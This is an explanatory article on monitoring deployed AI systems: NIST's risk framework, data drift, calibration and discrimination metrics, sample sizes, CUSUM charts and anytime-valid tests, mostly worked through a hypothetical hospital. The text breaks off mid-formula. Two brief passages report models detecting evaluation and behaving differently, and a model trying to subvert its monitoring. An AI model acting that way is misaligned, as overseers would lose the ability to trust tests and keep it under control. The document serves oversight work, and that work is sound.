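# Measuring and monitoring AI risks after deployment: how repeated testing supports decisions to recalibrate or remove a system

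## What monitoring after deployment is, and the argument for it

Monitoring after deployment is the repeated measurement of an AI system while people use it for real work. A hospital that uses a model to flag suspicious scans, or a bank that uses one to score loan applicants, keeps checking and recording how well the model performs. It uses these records to decide whether to leave the system alone, adjust it, restrict it or stop using it. The best-known guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The law also requires monitoring in some settings.

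This section uses four terms from engineering and statistics. A system in real use is in *production*, as opposed to development or testing. The *baseline* is the documented performance against which an organisation compares later measurements, often the result of the last test before release. An *outcome*, or label, is what turned out to be true in a case, such as whether a patient with a suspicious scan had cancer. *Drift* is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in how those cases relate to outcomes.

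### Why a test before release is not enough

A good test result can mislead because the test never resembled real use, or because real use has changed since.

Developers of pathology tools that look for tumours in tissue images, for example, may test them on collections in which tumours are far more common than in a laboratory's daily work. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, warn that predictive values from such collections, such as the share of flags that are correct, may not apply to routine practice. Suppose a tool catches 90 per cent of the slides that contain a tumour and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that do not. On a test set of 1,000 slides, half of them with tumours, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so nine flags in ten are correct. In a laboratory where 20 slides in 1,000 contain a tumour, the same tool with the same error rates flags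 18 correctly and 98 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in six is correct.

Tests that include the human user have a similar gap. Yousef and colleagues describe an experiment in which three pathologists reviewed 167 slide images with and without AI assistance. With assistance, average time per slide fell from 129 to 58 seconds, and the share of metastases they caught rose from 81.2 to 93.2 per cent, though that increase was not statistically significant. The experiment does not show whether a laboratory would issue its reports sooner, because a report involves much more than looking at the slide. A silent trial, in which the model runs on incoming patients without doctors seeing its output, is closer to real conditions, but it cannot show what doctors will do once they see the output.

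Systems that generate text add further difficulties. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that the same input can produce different outputs, so a single test run only samples the system's behaviour. They also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and may therefore behave differently in real use.

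### What changes after release

Let X stand for what the system receives about a case, such as a scan or a loan application, and Y for the outcome. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in their joint distribution, so that P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y). The joint distribution can be factored as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y), and the usual types of drift differ in which factor changes.

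In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases, P(X), changes, while the probability of each outcome for a given case, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, gives the example of an aging population. An 80-year-old with a given scan is as likely to be ill as before, but there are more 80-year-olds, and the model may perform poorly on them if the training data included few.

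*Label shift*, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but sick patients have the same symptoms as before. The model's probabilities are then too low for all patients. Someone who knows the new frequency can correct them with Bayes' theorem.

*Concept drift* is a change in the relationship between a system's inputs and the outcome it predicts. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) mentions the example of a sudden turn in the economy. Applicants with the same income and history as last year's reliable borrowers now default. *Shift Happens* rates concept drift as hard to adapt to, because the relationship has changed in an unknown way. An organisation usually needs fresh outcomes to learn the new relationship. Some writers use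 the term loosely for every kind of drift.

The system can also change when its surroundings do not. Developers often fine-tune a language model after release, training it further on new material such as user feedback. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explains that this can have unintended effects on behaviour because developers rarely know which of the model's billions of parameters produces which trait. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and keep notes between sessions, can change even when their parameters are frozen. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that they can degrade unnoticed as their stored memory drifts, sometimes while their replies still look well formed.

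People also change how they use a system after it is deployed. A participant in a NIST workshop asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way users change their behaviour because they work with the system. For example, a radiologist who has come to trust a tool that flags scans may look less carefully at the ones it leaves unflagged. More cancers would then go unnoticed, even though the tool was as accurate as at release.

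### NIST's framework and its MEASURE function

Much of the policy language on this subject comes from NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023. The framework has four functions. GOVERN covers policies and responsibilities, including procedures for phasing systems out. MAP covers context: what the system is for, whom it could harm, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. MEASURE covers testing and monitoring. MANAGE covers the response, including who may deactivate a system that performs out of line with its intended use.

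In August 2026 the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) noted that a revised version was in progress and that the White House had told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those instructions could affect some of what organisations are to measure, since the list includes fairness and environmental impact, but they do not affect the advice to test systems in use. NIST has also published a draft method for designing evaluations, the "TEVV-Athlon" (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), with comments open until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Newer federal documents may use "SI" in place of "AI", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "superintelligence" instead, as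 Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?*.

In the MEASURE section of its *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST asks organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly while in operation. Organisations should state the uncertainty of their measurements, compare results with benchmarks and report them formally. NIST adds that independent reviewers can reduce bias and conflicts of interest. Organisations should also monitor the system's behaviour in production (Measure 2.4), track both known and unanticipated risks (3.1), document measurable improvements or declines (4.3) and record which risks they will not or cannot measure. NIST sets no numerical thresholds and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it accepts.

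NIST writes that where "tradeoffs among the trustworthy characteristics arise", measurement provides "a traceable basis to inform ...". It lists possible responses, including recalibration, impact mitigation, and removal of the system from development or use. A decision is traceable if another person can use records to identify the measurements and system versions it was based on. Strictly, recalibration means adjusting a model's outputs so that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies again, though in policy texts the word often means any readjustment.

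NIST's sentence about measurement as a traceable basis for decisions concerns trade-offs among seven characteristics of AI systems: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. A bank faces such a trade-off if it could make its credit model more accurate by making it harder to explain. A model that has only become less accurate may not involve one. NIST also used the word "inform", which leaves the decision with managers, and "may include", which doesn't oblige them to pick any option on the list. The popular version is broader, roughly that regular testing gives a traceable basis for recalibrating or removing AI systems. Although this is a poor reading of the sentence, it is a fair summary of the whole framework, which also has items on documenting declines and on deactivating systems (Manage 2.4).

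### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the broader claim rests on four premises:

1. The performance of a system can change while it is in use.
2. Repeated measurement reveals the change.
3. A record of the measurements lets other people check what the organisation inferred from them.
4. The result can guide a choice among repair, mitigation and removal.

Mitigation here means a measure that reduces harm while the system stays in use, such as human review of its outputs.

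Any of these premises can fail on its own. A model's performance may decline in a setting where outcomes are known only years later, so nobody notices in time. Staff may notice the decline but not record which version was running. Managers may have a perfect record and still not know what to do, because accuracy can fall when a model has an easily fixed fault or when it is no longer useful. The argument also has an unstated premise that monitoring prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

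The claim about change has the most direct evidence. It requires only that some systems decay and that nobody can tell beforehand which ones will.

### How often performance declines

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, set out to measure what they call AI ageing. They took four standard types of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) and 32 datasets, which makes 128 combinations. For each one they simulated deployments at randomly chosen dates. A model learned from the year of data before the date t₀, and they then tested it on data from dT days later. Their measure was the ratio of the later mean squared error to the error at the time of training:

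E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A value of 1 means no change, and a value of 2 means the squared error has doubled. The researchers kept only combinations that predicted well at the outset and chose datasets without abrupt jumps, to see what happens when nothing in the data would alarm a user. They observed degradation in 91 per cent of the combinations.

The models' errors changed over time in different ways. Some models worsened slowly. A neural network on weather data stayed accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error barely changed but the spread widened, so individual predictions became less reliable in a way that an average would have hidden. Some errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle.

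Towards Data Science's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* applied the figure to machine learning in general, which the experiment does not support. Vela and colleagues simulated deployments rather than sampling products in use, and their simulations left out the retraining that many operators would do. Of the 32 datasets, 15 cover flight delays at US airports and 11 cover share prices, and neither the airports nor the shares are independent of one another. Vela and colleagues also give no numerical criterion for what counts as degradation. The share-price results may also overstate degradation, because if a share doubles in value and the model's percentage error stays the same, the squared error in dollars is four times as large.

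Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data may trigger but does not fully explain. This seems too strong. If the joint distribution of cases and outcomes had stayed the same, a model's expected error on new cases would not depend on its age, apart from some advantage on days close to the training period, so the distribution must have changed. They do show that the change can be invisible in a plot of the quantity being predicted, and that the damage depends heavily on the model.

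Other work points the same way, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that models commonly perform worse on data from after their training period, even large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, covers a study of models that predict death in hospital from 1.83 million discharge records in Maryland. The study found that ten-fold cross-validation, a standard test before release, is a limited guide to long-term reliability. In this test, the developer trains on nine tenths of a dataset, tests on the remaining tenth and repeats this ten times. Every tenth comes from the same period, so the test doesn't measure how the model performs on later data.

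By contrast, *Drift Happens* (2026) reports that eight text classifiers decayed by only 2.5 to 2.9 per cent when tested on later material from the preprint server arXiv. They still scored around 95 per cent on a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where chance is 50. An operator of such a classifier could reasonably check it far less often than a bank checks a credit model in a recession.

### What there is to monitor

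Accuracy is only one of the things that can get worse after deployment. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table come from workshop participants' remarks.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether a model has gone stale |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Speed on given hardware, downtime |
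| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How well people and the system perform together over time |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Whether a model tries to subvert its monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it keep to laws, standards and directives? | Whether use stays within the developer's acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on people outside the transaction |

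Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted the scheme from 23 papers, with some help from three language models that classified the abstracts. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025, where participants criticised the draft. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into the revised categories. NIST puts attendance at over 250, although its figures for the individual workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The literature review eventually grew to 87 papers.

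The result organizes what experts think about, including a long list of their complaints, but it is not evidence about which kinds of monitoring work. Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. Their counts show that workshop participants put somewhat more emphasis on human factors, and less on security, than the papers did.

The decline that Vela and colleagues measured concerns only functionality. An organisation that monitors only functionality could learn that its model has become less accurate, but it could not find the trade-offs NIST describes, because that requires measuring at least two characteristics of the same system.

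## Choosing what to measure and setting a baseline

An organisation can't measure everything that might go wrong with a system, so it lists the risks and starts with the most serious. NIST's *Measure*, the part of its Playbook that suggests actions for the MEASURE function, recommends that order. Each risk needs a metric, a source of cases to compute it on, a baseline, a statement of uncertainty, a limit at which somebody must act, and a testing interval. These choices constrain one another. If the limit is close to the baseline, for instance, the organisation needs many more cases to tell whether the system has crossed it, so it has to wait longer for an answer.

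A hypothetical hospital uses a model to score 1,000 patients a month for their risk of serious deterioration, such as an emergency transfer to intensive care. Nurses receive an alert when a patient's score passes a cut-off. In the launch month, 100 of the patients deteriorate, the mean predicted risk is 10 per cent, and the AUC, a measure of ranking explained below, is 0.80.

| | Deteriorated | Did not | Total |
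|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 64 | 180 | 244 |
| No alert | 36 | 720 | 756 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

### From a risk to a metric

Suppose the top risk on the hospital's list is that patients deteriorate without anyone noticing. The share of deteriorating patients who had an alert is a sensible but imperfect metric, because a nurse may notice a patient who had no alert or ignore an alert that was right. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends deciding whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct before looking for evidence. "Alerts went out for 64 of the 100 patients who deteriorated" is about a criterion, which the hospital can count. "The model makes the wards safer" is about a construct, an abstract quality, and the count supports it only weakly.

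NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon method also defines the objective before the metric. Corporate Compliance Insights lists the method's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate", and interprets their order as an attempt to keep evaluation from becoming a checklist.

Some risks will have no metric. For example, alerts may draw nurses away from patients without alerts, and no hospital record shows where a nurse's attention went. NIST asks organisations to record such risks, and the record should also explain why they are not measuring them. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says that being unable to measure a risk does not make it either high or low. Without this record, someone who later reads a year of good monitoring reports could not tell whether the hospital had found no problem or had never checked for one.

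The gaps probably follow a pattern. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that performance and drift receive much more attention than responsible use, which includes fairness and privacy. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues ran mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get.

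### Ranking and probabilities

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the rate of false alerts at every possible cut-off. It is also a simple proportion:

AUC = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one patient with the event and one without

The hospital has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs at launch. An AUC of 0.80 means that the patient who deteriorated had the higher score in 72,000 of them; with random scores, this would be true of about 45,000. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it misses errors in the size of the predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all its probabilities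 by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but surgeons following the model would then withhold advanced surgery from women who very probably had cancer.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The simplest check is the O:E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. For the hospital this is 100 / (1,000 × 0.10) = 1. A ratio of 1 can conceal errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest. A statistician can look for those by fitting a line on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

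logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The *calibration intercept* is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. An intercept above zero means that the predictions are too low overall. The *calibration slope* is the value of b when the statistician estimates both a and b. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough.

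A straight line can still miss a model that is right at both ends of the scale and wrong in the middle. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) can pick that up. The analyst sorts the N patients into groups by predicted risk, with n_k patients in group k, and computes:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |mean prediction in group k − share of group k with the event|

The ECE doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low, and it depends on how the analyst groups the patients. Chance also raises it, so even if the hospital's model were perfectly calibrated, its ECE would be about 2 percentage points in a month with ten groups of 100 patients.

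The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between prediction and outcome, with y = 1 for patients who had the event and y = 0 for the rest:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower score is better. The score reflects both discrimination and calibration, so a worse score doesn't show which has failed. It also depends on how common the event is. At the hospital, where 10 per cent of patients deteriorate, predicting 10 per cent for every patient would score 0.09. If only 5 per cent deteriorated, predicting 5 per cent for everyone would get a better score, 0.0475, although the predictions would be just as uninformative.

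Discrimination and calibration are worth tracking separately because one can fail while the other holds. When Van Calster and colleagues evaluated ADNEX on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23 per cent more cancers than it had predicted. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination stayed stable while calibration deteriorated, a change that a hospital monitoring only AUC would have missed.

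### Alerts

Nurses at the hospital act on alerts, so the hospital also needs measures that depend on the cut-off:

Sensitivity = patients with the event and an alert / all patients with the event = 64/100 = 64%

Specificity = patients with neither event nor alert / all patients without the event = 720/900 = 80%

Positive predictive value = correct alerts / all alerts = 64/244 = 26%

Sensitivity does not account for false alerts, so a model that sent an alert for every patient would reach 100 per cent. The hospital therefore reports sensitivity alongside the number of false alerts, which is 180 a month, or about 2.8 for each correct one. That number does not reflect how long each false alert keeps a nurse busy. The positive predictive value also changes with the frequency of the event, as in the pathology example earlier. Staff can change all of these figures by moving the cut-off, without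 changing the model.

Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor choice here. The hospital's model scores 78.4 per cent, while a model that never sent an alert would score 90. Accuracy can also fall when recalibration improves a model's probabilities. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, accuracy fell but every strictly proper measure improved. (A measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score; the Brier score is one example.) Net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, is more useful for deciding whether a model is worth using.

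### Test sets, live cases and benchmarks

The hospital can compute these measures on a fixed test set or on incoming patients. If it reran an unchanged model on last year's patients, it would get the same AUC every time, however different this year's patients were. A fixed test set helps detect changes in the system itself, such as an unannounced update by the supplier. Guan and colleagues mention a study in which researchers repeated questions from a radiology examination several months apart, and GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5 per cent of the time. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers could have estimated by asking each question several times on the same day. Testing on incoming patients can also reveal changes in the patient population, but the hospital has to wait for their outcomes.

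A benchmark is a fixed test set that many developers share, so it is good for comparing models. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on the statistics of evaluation, distinguishes two quantities that can be confused when only a single score is given. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the set, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the set contains only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

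An average score also does not show how a model fails. NIST tested 22 language models, and a group of them averaged roughly 83 per cent on two tasks, reading tables and judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, and more of the variation was between questions. An operator could route a known type of hard question to a person, but would find it harder to plan around answers that change from one run to the next.

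Even generalized accuracy extends only to questions like those in the benchmark. A high score on medical examination questions is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a hospital's own patients, whose records have gaps and whose nurses may not act on an alert. NIST notes that claims about a capability often don't match what the benchmark measured, and lists this among the open questions of measurement science. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that keeps its questions secret, which prevents models from memorising them but does not make them resemble local cases. Five radiology societies recommend in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) that users test a model's accuracy on the target population before introducing it.

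### The baseline and its uncertainty

Guan and colleagues define degradation as a fall below the baseline by more than a margin chosen in advance:

current performance < baseline − margin

The hospital could take its baseline from the developer's published results, but those describe other patients. It could use the model's results at launch in its own wards, which would show whether the model has become worse. Or it could use how the wards performed before they had the model, which is closer to showing whether the model is worth having. NIST advises using some form of human baseline for systems that assist or replace people, but acknowledges that one is hard to construct because people and machines do the work differently.

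Whichever it chooses, the hospital should keep the baseline fixed. If it compared each month with the one before, sensitivity could fall by a point a month for a year, twelve points in all, without any monthly drop exceeding a five-point margin.

One month's figure is less solid than it looks. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give the standard error of a sensitivity s as:

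SE = √(s(1 − s) / number of events) = √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.048

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 9 points either way, or 55 to 73 per cent. The 900 patients who did not deteriorate do not narrow this interval. Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no more than 10 points wide in total. The hospital would need about 354 events to achieve that, which would take three and a half months to collect.

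Other measures need different amounts of data. By the same kind of calculation, the hospital's AUC for one month is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, and its O:E ratio could lie between 0.83 and 1.20. Estimates of the calibration slope are even less precise. In a simulation of a model for deep-vein thrombosis, *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports an average interval for the slope that is 0.46 wide with about 100 events and 0.33 wide with 200.

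In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies of a covid-19 model that they assumed was perfectly calibrated. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events. For patients with a predicted risk below 5 per cent, the calibration curves put the observed risk anywhere from about 0 to 30 per cent by chance. They consider the common rule of at least 100 events and 100 non-events a starting point, and say that the number required depends on the model and the setting.

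### How long it takes to detect a decline

A precise estimate and a reliable test are separate goals, and Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, calculate sample sizes for both. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from p₀ = 0.64 to p₁ = 0.59. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm (a signal of decline when there is none) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of events it needs is approximately:

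n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]² ≈ 580

At 100 events a month, that takes roughly six months. Larger falls show up much sooner:

| Sensitivity falls to | Events needed | Time | Extra patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | about 580 | six months | 29 |
| 54% | about 150 | six weeks | 15 |
| 44% | about 40 | under two weeks | 8 |

Small declines deserve attention. As the last column shows, the model misses more additional patients during a five-point fall than during a twenty-point fall, because the smaller fall goes undetected for longer.

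These figures treat the 64 per cent as exact. If the hospital estimated it from only the 100 events of the launch month, its chance of detecting a five-point fall would stay below 30 per cent however much data it collected later, because the baseline itself is so uncertain. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) frames monitoring as a comparison of two samples, which accounts for this uncertainty. With equal samples before and after, the hospital would need about 1,170 events in each, or nearly a year of data on either side. A long silent trial before launch could supply some of the baseline data.

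The *Measure* page lists the appropriate interval for checking as a question for organisations, and participants in the NIST workshops left it open. For the hospital, the interval depends largely on the size of the change it wants to detect. It can compute sensitivity every month to look for a collapse, but one month has too few events to show whether sensitivity has fallen by five points. For that, it should pool about six months of events. If it checks the growing total every month, it would need a stricter test, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

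### Small groups of patients

NIST suggests breaking results down by characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region, because a good average can hide a failure in one group. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's patients speak little English, and 10 of them deteriorate each month. An estimate of sensitivity for this group based on one month of data would be uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 64 to 59 per cent would take 58 months.

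Monitoring the group separately is still worthwhile if the failure is large. If sensitivity for these patients drops to 34 per cent and stays at 64 for everyone else, the overall figure falls only to 61, and the hospital would need about 1,600 events, or sixteen months, to detect the change. Within the group, about 20 events would be enough, which would take two months. The hospital can therefore promise to detect a large failure in a small group, but not a modest disadvantage, which it should list among the risks it cannot measure. Pooling data with other hospitals would help if they use the same model and define the event in the same way.

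### Limits for action

The size of decline the hospital should accept depends on its risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and can't be determined statistically. NIST advises organisations to define acceptable limits and say what should happen when a system crosses them. The limit is easier to judge when it is expressed in patients. A fall to 59 per cent means five more missed deteriorations a month, or 60 a year. If the clinicians consider that intolerable, the margin has to be less than five percentage points, and the hospital must find more data or accept weaker evidence.

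Van Calster and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the cut-off of the model itself. For ADNEX, doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the predicted risk of cancer reaches 10 per cent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed cut-offs from 5 to 40 per cent. Competent people evidently disagree about such trade-offs, so the choice of a limit should not be left to whoever programs the monitor.

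The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the hospital does after a signal. If it only reviews some patient records, a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm may be tolerable. The hospital can then test for the five-point fall with about 270 events, in under three months. Switching the model off on equally weak evidence could deprive patients of useful alerts. The hospital could reasonably set a loose limit for investigating and a strict one for restricting or withdrawing the model.

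The hospital should write down both limits before it sees the data. Suppose the alerts catch 57 of 100 patients next month. A manager who wants to keep the model can call this noise, since 57 lies within the interval around the baseline, while one who wants to remove it can point to a seven-point drop. If nobody set a limit beforehand, each can choose one that gives the answer they prefer, and either decision will appear to follow from the measurement. If a dated limit is on file, an outsider can check whether the hospital kept to it.

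A limit set in advance may still be a bad one, and NIST recommends reviewing metrics regularly. The hospital can revise its limit if it records its reason and applies the new limit only to data that nobody has seen yet.

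## Detecting decline when outcomes are known

Once the hospital has a baseline and a limit for action, it has to keep checking the model against them for as long as the model is in use. Every check can produce a false alarm, and guarding against false alarms delays the detection of real declines. This section assumes that staff learn within days whether each patient deteriorated, so the hospital can score every prediction. The next section covers other methods for late and missing outcomes.

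### A test with a tolerated decline

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin and colleagues treat monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests. Let M₀ be the model's performance at baseline, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest fall that the hospital will tolerate. The two hypotheses are:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The hospital keeps to H₀, the null hypothesis, until it sees data that would be very unlikely if H₀ were true.

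The tolerance prevents alarms about trivial declines, but it also makes larger declines harder to detect. In the previous section, the hospital needed about 150 events to detect a fall in sensitivity from 64 to 54 per cent, because it was testing for any fall. If it tolerates a fall of five percentage points, it has to show that sensitivity is below 59 per cent. By the same formula, detecting the fall to 54 per cent then takes about 600 events, or six months. A fall to exactly 59 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm in such a test, however many patients the hospital includes. The tolerance τ should therefore be smaller than the smallest decline that the hospital wants to catch.

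Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed floor, where H₀ is that M₁ is at least some required value. This test suits cases where a regulator or contract sets a minimum. It also avoids the uncertainty of an estimated baseline, because the floor is a chosen number.

One recommended approach is to test first for a change in the data, and to test performance only if that test detects one. This order makes sense when outcomes are expensive to collect. A hospital that already has the outcomes can test performance directly, which avoids missing a decline when the first test fails to detect the change that caused it.

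### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If the hospital tests each week's patients separately and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

On average there will be 2.6 false alarms. Staff who have investigated two or three of these may be slow to investigate the next alarm, which could be real.

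If each week's test includes all patients so far, instead of only that week's, the tests share data. The chance of at least one false alarm then rises more slowly with each test, but it still rises. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a stream of up to 1,000 random yes-or-no results whose true rate never changed. A standard test at the 10 per cent level kept false alarms within that rate when they applied it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but soon exceeded it when they applied it repeatedly as data came in.

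The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error among the tests. With 52 tests a year, each one gets about 0.1 per cent, and the hospital needs a result about 3.1 standard deviations from the baseline instead of 1.6. If the monitoring has no end date, the shares have to keep shrinking. One scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas examined halves the share at every test. If the total is 5 per cent, the tenth test gets only 0.005 per cent, and the tests become strict so quickly that the extra data never make up for it. A gentler scheme shrinks the shares in proportion to the inverse square of the test's number and gives the tenth test 0.03 per cent. Both schemes were more conservative than the sequential methods described below, because Bonferroni's correction does not account for the overlap between successive tests.

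### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories addressed this problem with control charts long before AI. A control chart plots a measurement at regular intervals and raises an alarm when a point falls outside a limit, usually three standard deviations from the expected value.

Suppose the hospital's model keeps predicting 100 deteriorations a month, but the true average rises to 115, giving an O:E ratio of 1.15. For 1,000 patients with a 10 per cent risk, the standard deviation of the monthly count is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5, so the rise is about 1.6 standard deviations. A three-sigma limit lies at about 128 events. The chart therefore has only about a 9 per cent chance of detecting the change in any one month, and detection takes eleven months on average.

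The chart is slow because it considers each month alone, and five months of 115 events are much stronger evidence than one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the evidence up. Let z_t be the month's excess in standard deviations, (events − 100) / 9.5. Starting from S₀ = 0, the hospital computes:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The CUSUM chart raises an alarm when the cumulative sum S_t reaches the threshold h. The allowance k, often half the change that the operator wants to detect, keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The floor at zero stops good months from lowering the sum so far that it hides a later decline.

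With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a month with exactly 100 events leaves the sum at zero. After the rise, each month adds about 1.1 on average. If every month had exactly 115 events, the sum would rise to 1.1, 2.2, 3.2, 4.3 and then 5.4, exceeding h and raising an alarm in the fifth month. A lower h gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The figures below come from a standard approximation for normally distributed data.

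| h | Average time to detect the rise | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 months | 10 years | 33% |
| 4 | 4.4 months | 28 years | 13% |
| 5 | 5.3 months | 78 years | 5% |

The same method works for sensitivity. A fall from 64 to 59 per cent is about one standard deviation of the monthly figure. With h = 3 the alarm comes after about six months on average, and with h = 5 after nearly ten. The one-off test in the previous section also needed six months, but it covers only patients treated after the decline began, and nobody knows that date in advance.

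CUSUM is vulnerable to errors in the baseline. If the launch month happened to be a good one and the true average had been 105 all along, the version with h = 5 would raise a false alarm after about three years on average instead of 78. An error of five events is quite ordinary for an estimate from a single month. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) points out that the classical theory of such charts generally assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known. The theory also guarantees only a long average wait until a false alarm, so a chart that runs indefinitely will eventually raise one.

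### Tests that stay valid at every look

A newer family of methods limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. Statisticians call them anytime-valid.

One form is the *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, recomputed as cases arrive, with a 95 per cent chance that *all* of them contain the true value. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one, but the operator can check the results after every patient and stop at any time.

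The other form uses betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each outcome, that the model makes more errors than it should. If the model is as good as the hospital believes, the bets are fair or worse than fair, and no strategy can make the gambler richer on average. If the gambler becomes rich anyway, the hospital has reason to doubt the model. The gambler's money M_t is then a *test martingale* (strictly a supermartingale, if the bets may be worse than fair). Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can produce a fortune:

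P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

If an operator raises an alarm when the money reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply this to a model's errors. Let z_t be the error in case t, ε the permitted error rate, and λ_t the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier cases:

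M_t = M_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε))

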